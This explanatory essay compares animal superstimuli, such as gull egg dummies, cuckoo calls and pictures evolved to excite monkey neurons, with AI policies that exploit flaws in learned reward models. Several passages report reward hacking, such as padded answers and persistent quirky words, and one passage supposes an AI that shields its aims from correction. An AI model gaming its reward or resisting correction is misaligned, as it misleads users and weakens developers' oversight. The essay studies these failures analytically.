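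A colour picture of 256 × 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers. One gradient calculation shows how a small change to each number would affect the evaluator's score, whereas a biologist who changed one number at a time would need a separate test for each.

Parasites' signals have evolved for much longer than AI policies are trained, but under tighter constraints. Over many generations, any cuckoo begging call that brought more food could spread. But each new variant had to arise by chance, and a chick with that call still had to grow, escape predators and learn to fly. Training can sacrifice almost any quality of a policy's outputs that the evaluator doesn't score, unless a KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from its reference model.

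The lack of meaningless superstimuli in the animal literature is therefore weak evidence that animals would not respond to any.

### Pictures evolved to excite a neuron

A better test gives a biological evaluator a machine's search. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, used neurons in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing where many neurons respond strongly to faces, bodies or other objects. The neuron's firing rate served as the score. An image generator trained on more than a million photographs turned lists of 4,096 numbers, called codes, into pictures. The search worked like this:

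1. The generator makes 40 pictures, which at first are random grey textures.
2. The monkey sees each picture for a tenth of a second while electrodes record the neuron.
3. A program keeps the codes of the 10 pictures that produced the most firing. It makes 30 new codes by combining and randomly changing the more successful ones.
4. The cycle repeats for up to 250 generations, over one to three hours.

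A full run covered about 7,500 different pictures. Firing in response to the evolved pictures rose significantly in 45 of 46 experiments on six monkeys. The researchers also showed ordinary pictures of faces, bodies and places for comparison. The strongest response to an evolved picture was significantly higher than the strongest response to an ordinary one in only 24 experiments, about half. It was significantly lower in one, and the other 21 showed no significant difference.

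Some of the evolved pictures were recognizable. On three different days, the pictures evolved for one neuron that responded most to monkeys' faces and torsos showed a brown object topped by a smaller pink or brown area with dark spots. A picture evolved for another recording site resembled a member of the animal-care staff in a protective mask and gown. Pictures for other sites showed a black dot on a tan background, which may have represented a single eye, or shapes that matched no known object.

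Ponce and colleagues also ran the search on units in an artificial image-recognition network. Most of the evolved pictures activated their unit more strongly than any of 1.4 million photographs did. The picture evolved for the honeycomb unit activated it about 1.4 times as strongly as the best photograph. In the network's last layer, the evolved pictures matched the units' categories. Artificial evaluators can therefore yield recognizable superstimuli too, at least when the search is limited to images from a generator trained on photographs.

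### The same neuron with two generators

The generator strongly affects how the resulting image looks. Wang and Ponce (2026, *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*) ran two searches at once for the same recording site. One used the 2019 generator, which tends to produce textures without whole objects, and the other used a generator that makes realistic pictures of objects. In one experiment, the first search ended with a brown curved surface and the second with a bird-like creature on grass. The two images made the site fire about equally. Both contained a curved edge, which in the second was the bird's neck.

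For late-stage neurons, the two generators succeeded about equally often, in 67 and 65 of 106 experiments, and reached similar firing rates. Units in artificial networks responded more strongly to the optimized textures than to the optimized objects in every layer, including the last. The researchers used both generators on neurons and artificial units, so this is a real difference between the evaluators. But a generator that can make only objects will produce an object whatever the neuron requires, so a recognizable result is weak evidence by itself of what the neuron requires.

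Wang and Ponce also measured how firing changed as they altered a final picture step by step. After successful searches, firing fell on both sides of a peak in 52% of the tests that showed a significant effect, and rose or fell steadily in only 12%. After unsuccessful searches, the figures were 25% and 36%. Some responses may therefore seem to rise without limit only because the experiment stopped short of the peak. Ponce and colleagues had suggested in 2019 that the evolved pictures lie further along a neuron's preferred scale than anything the animal would normally see. The later results fit that suggestion, but show that firing often peaks at some point on the scale and then falls.

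### Following a gradient into the brain

Researchers cannot calculate a neuron's gradient directly, so they fit an artificial network to predict its firing and follow that network's gradient instead. In *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) did this for V4, a middle stage of visual processing, and drove chosen groups of neurons beyond the levels that natural pictures produce. They could also raise one group's activity while largely avoiding its neighbours.

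The network that predicts neurons' responses is itself a learned evaluator, and it can fail on optimized pictures. In *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020) fitted a network that explained about 40% of the variation in neurons' responses to new ordinary pictures. Such networks did not predict the responses to pictures the researchers had altered to deceive the monkeys.

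In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) reduced this problem by refitting the predicting network after each day's recordings, much as developers relabel a policy's latest answers. They made small changes to photographs to shift the firing of 21 recording sites in the inferior temporal cortex. Between the second and sixth days, the effect of the smallest changes grew by a factor of 2.7.

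For 17 sites, the researchers altered photographs from the category that the site responded to least, such as dogs. The sites fired an average of 310 times a second for the altered photographs, compared with 216 for photographs from the categories they responded to most. By the study's measure of distance between pictures, the alteration was as large as turning about 33 pixels from black to white. The altered photographs usually did not resemble the category that the site responded to most at all.

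### Whether the search or the evaluator produces nonsense

The experiments with neurons and artificial networks fit into a simple table:

| Evaluator | Search limited to a photograph-trained generator | Gradient search that alters a photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Monkey neurons | Face-like and body-like pictures, and some unidentifiable shapes | Strong responses to pictures that usually look nothing like the neurons' favourites |
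| Units in artificial networks | Pictures that match the unit's category, in the last layer | In an ordinary network, small changes that shift the response by more than 10 times its normal variation |

For both kinds of evaluator, the gradient search found pictures less related to what the evaluator normally responds to. The search therefore explains much of why nonsense appears in machine cases but rarely in animal cases.

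An evaluator's sensitivity to small changes seems to depend more on how it learned than on whether it is biological. Guo and colleagues found that the monkey's neurons were about 10 times less sensitive to such changes than units in an ordinary artificial network, but slightly more sensitive than networks trained on deliberately altered pictures.

Yuan and colleagues offer evidence that the evaluator plays a stronger role. They altered faces to fool a group of 14 artificial networks, but the pictures had essentially no effect on monkeys' neurons or on people, even when the changes were easy to see. Their best methods for making a human face register as a monkey's succeeded with the neurons only about 20% of the time. However, *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) reports that a better search changes this result. Small changes designed with ordinary networks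 hardly affected what people saw, but equally small changes designed with networks trained to resist such attacks strongly altered it. The researchers could also steer people towards seeing a category chosen in advance.

People in that experiment reported seeing a different kind of object, whereas people who read high-scoring gibberish find no meaning in it. Part of the contrast between animals and machines arises because people describe the stimuli in both cases. They call a string of tokens meaningless because it means nothing to them, and a thin striped rod might look just as odd to an adult gull.

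An animal's choice also depends on many neurons. A picture that excites one neuron involved in a gull's decision to retrieve an egg may not affect the rest. But the search still worked when Ponce and colleagues used the average response of up to 32 neighbouring recording sites as the score. Firing rose at 61%, 93% and 99.5% of the sites in three monkeys. Nobody has run such a search on egg retrieval, begging or courtship, and none of these experiments used text.

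### Who bears the cost

Ants attacked the beetles that stayed on beer bottles, and reed warblers that raise a cuckoo usually lose their own brood. A reward model isn't harmed when it overrates a padded answer. Its score changes the policy, and the users and the developer bear the consequences. The policy can also continue the rewarded behavior after the reward is removed, as ChatGPT did when it kept mentioning goblins.

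Natural selection can act directly on an animal's harmful response because the animal that responds is the one harmed. In AI training, however, the reward model stays the same no matter how harmful its errors are, until a developer intervenes.

The policy is more like the cuckoo than the host, because each generation of cuckoos inherits whichever call brought more food. But a policy can pad its answers without wanting anything, so this similarity doesn't show that it is cheating.

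### What corrects the mistake

Animals lose interest in a repeated stimulus, but a frozen reward model gives an answer the same score however many similar ones it has scored before. Gull chicks pecked less at a physical model they had seen too often, and one of the monkey neurons that Ponce and colleagues studied fired less in response to the comparison pictures as the session went on. The reward model's constant scoring helps explain how a habit can appear in almost every output. Readers would tire of the word "galactic" long before it appeared in every story, but the reward model in Baldo and colleagues' experiment did not lower its scores as the word became more common.

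Experience doesn't always correct an animal. Gulls that had incubated an odd dummy egg often came to prefer it. Hosts' defences against cuckoos take many generations to evolve, and cuckoos evolve in response. Developers can act much faster by retraining an evaluator, comparing the new policy with the old one, or withdrawing a model within days, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update. But somebody has to notice the problem first, whereas an animal can lose interest without outside help.

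### Whether there was a target

Natural selection has no intentions, so a gull that prefers an egg twice the normal length is making a mistake only by a standard that biologists supply, such as the number of young it raises.

Developers have a purpose, so they can ask people whether an output serves it. The animal studies seldom include an equivalent check. For example, Freeman's counts of butterflies and Gwynne and Rentz's counts of beetles don't show how much the mistakes reduced the number of offspring.

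This difference has changed the meaning of "superstimulus". A biologist's definition requires only that the stimulus draw a stronger response than the natural one. *Superstimuli* (2022), an entry on Alignment Forum, a website about making AI systems act as people intend, also requires harm. It limits the term to modern inventions that satisfy human desires better than anything in our ancestors' surroundings but damage survival, reproduction or other important goals. By that definition, a dummy egg that a gull preferred to its own would not count if the gull incubated it for an afternoon without harm.

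### What a superstimulus reveals about the evaluator

A superstimulus shows that some combination of its features raises the response, but many different evaluators could respond to the same combination. Tinbergen and Perdeck explained the response to the thin red rod by its resemblance to a beak seen from below, but Ross-Smith's test with another dummy counted against that explanation.

Ponce and colleagues ran a more systematic check in three monkeys. They used an artificial network to find 10 photographs that were very similar to a neuron's evolved picture, 10 that were moderately similar and 10 that were very different. Of the photographs, the neurons responded most to the similar ones and least to the very different ones, but they responded even more to the evolved pictures. So the evolved pictures contained information about how the neurons respond to ordinary scenes.

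The altered dog photographs in Guo and colleagues' experiment are much less informative. Anyone who tried to infer a neuron's preferred category from one of them would probably guess wrong. An exaggerated superstimulus can point to a feature the evaluator uses in ordinary cases, but an alien one may show only how the evaluator responds to changes that ordinary cases never tested.

Running several searches under different limits helps. Comparing the bird-like creature with the brown surface revealed the curved edge, which neither would have revealed alone. The same approach should work on a reward model. A researcher could search for high-scoring answers in several styles and look for what they have in common.

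Researchers can also look inside a machine evaluator, as *SteerRM* describes for bold text, and they can retrain it. Zhang and colleagues did this to show that a small share of the training comparisons can create a bias towards lists, though other reward models may have acquired that bias in another way. A biologist can record from some of a gull's neurons but can't repeat the species' evolution with different ancestors, and usually has to rely on more experiments with dummies.

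### Whether ice cream exaggerates anything

Writers on AI alignment often use food as their example. *Superstimuli* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of the dangers of advanced AI, as writing that a candy bar contains more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than anything in the environment where human taste evolved. Others have made the same claim about ice cream.

One reader objected online that the claim is false, because early humans had both honey and animal fat. These are the figures from the exchange:

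| Food | Sugar | Fat |
|---|---|---|
| Typical ice cream | 20% | 10% |
| Ice cream that people liked best in an experiment | 15% | 15% |
| Half honey, half animal fat | 41% | 50% |
| Honey-baked ham | 4% | 6% |

A mixture with less honey and more fat would also contain more salt than ice cream. Honey-baked ham, which someone else offered as proof that people do like honey with fatty meat, contains far less sugar and fat than ice cream.

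The reply to the objection was to concede the point and make a different argument. People ended up loving ice cream, which didn't exist when their tastes evolved, and its appeal depends on details, such as being cold, that nobody would have predicted from the value of sugar and fat.

The figures are evidence against the idea that taste simply responds more strongly to more sugar and fat. The best-liked ice cream had less sugar than typical ice cream, which suggests that liking peaks at some level of sugar, as gull chicks' response peaked for rods of medium thickness. But the objection doesn't show that people often ate fat with honey. If they rarely did, natural selection had little chance to shape a response to the mixture.

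The same reader suggested that cold may weaken a natural dislike of excessive sweetness while the sugar still reaches the blood, since melted ice cream and warm cola taste too sweet. If that is right, ice cream appeals to people partly because it gets around a safeguard, which makes it less like an oversized egg. Another participant thought the cold might only distract people from the sweetness, and neither had tested their explanation.

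### A tasting of bear fat and honey

Yudkowsky also uses food to argue that nobody can predict what preferences a trained system will have. In his example, aliens who know that evolution favoured a taste for fat, sugar and salt might expect people to love raw bear fat with honey and salt flakes, but would not think of ice cream. The example also appears in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

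*And it was surprisingly good* describes a tasting in which about ten people ate rendered bear fat with honey and salt. Six of them rated it out of 10 and rated ice cream from memory. Both foods averaged 8.5. Three people preferred ice cream, two preferred the bear fat and one rated them equally. These ratings show that the aliens' guess would not have been absurd, but such a small group of volunteers can't establish what most people would prefer, and novelty may have helped the bear fat.

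Yudkowsky replied that the snack is not a popular supermarket treat. Others answered that bears are hard to farm, so its absence from shops is weak evidence of how much people would like it. A food's popularity depends on supply, cost and custom as well as on how much people enjoy it.

One commenter argued that better-informed aliens could have predicted much more, because they could have worked out that people would farm plant-eating animals, that cream is easier to digest in quantity than pure fat, and that people avoid unfamiliar meat because of parasites. Another pointed out that such explanations are much easier to find in hindsight. Predicting chocolate ice cream would take detailed knowledge of human biology and of the plants and animals people live among, probably more than anyone has about future AI systems.

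### The case for using the analogy

Alignment writers use food and gulls as examples of how a response can work well in familiar conditions and fail outside them. Yudkowsky's candy-bar passage describes a point "that wasn't in the training dataset", which is close to the explanation of extremal Goodhart. Natural selection acted on gulls for a very long time, and their errors had real consequences, yet they still prefer giant eggs. So more training on ordinary cases can't be relied on to remove flaws that only unusual cases expose.

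The results with learned evaluators also support a modest version of the argument about ice cream, which is that an alien might predict a taste for sweet and fatty food without predicting ice cream. A developer could have guessed that answers would get longer and pictures more colourful, but nobody seems to have predicted goblins, or a red tint from one evaluator and a purple one from another.

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* makes a more specific argument about a hypothetical AI that learns as a brain does. One part of the AI gives out reward according to fixed rules, much as pain and pleasure do in people. Another part gradually adjusts the AI's desires to predict that reward. As the desires match the reward more closely, they also match its mistakes, so further learning pushes the AI towards exploiting those mistakes. On this account, a person who acquires a taste for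 sweets resembles both the reward model and the policy. This removes one weakness of the comparison with gulls, in which a gull's response to a dummy egg usually corresponds only to the evaluator.

### The case against it

People can act on what they know about a superstimulus. The same essay gives the example of its writer, who has never smoked for fear of becoming addicted. It calls this deliberate incomplete exploration, meaning that an agent avoids an experience because it would change what the agent wants. An AI might do this to protect good aims or to keep bad ones from being corrected. Gulls lack this kind of foresight, so evidence about them can't show how a system that has it would behave.

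Tastes also change with learning. A commenter on the bear-fat tasting noted that many Germans enjoy raw pork because they trust it to be safe, and that people who have made themselves sick on sugar often want less of it. On this view, the food examples wrongly treat human desires as fixed and mysterious. The objection applies less to a frozen reward model, which doesn't change until someone retrains it.

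Another objection is that the analogy treats evolution as the counterpart of the developer. Developers can judge an evaluator's preference to be wrong and deliberately correct it, which evolution could not do with a gull's. Arguing from people's failure to follow evolution's "goal" may therefore exaggerate how helpless developers are. Defenders of the analogy can answer that developers often find a habit only after release, and that removing one bias can strengthen another.

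The comparison also doesn't show how likely or serious a failure will be. Even the gull chicks' preference for the rod varied widely between experiments, and its strength doesn't indicate how much a particular chatbot will pad its answers.
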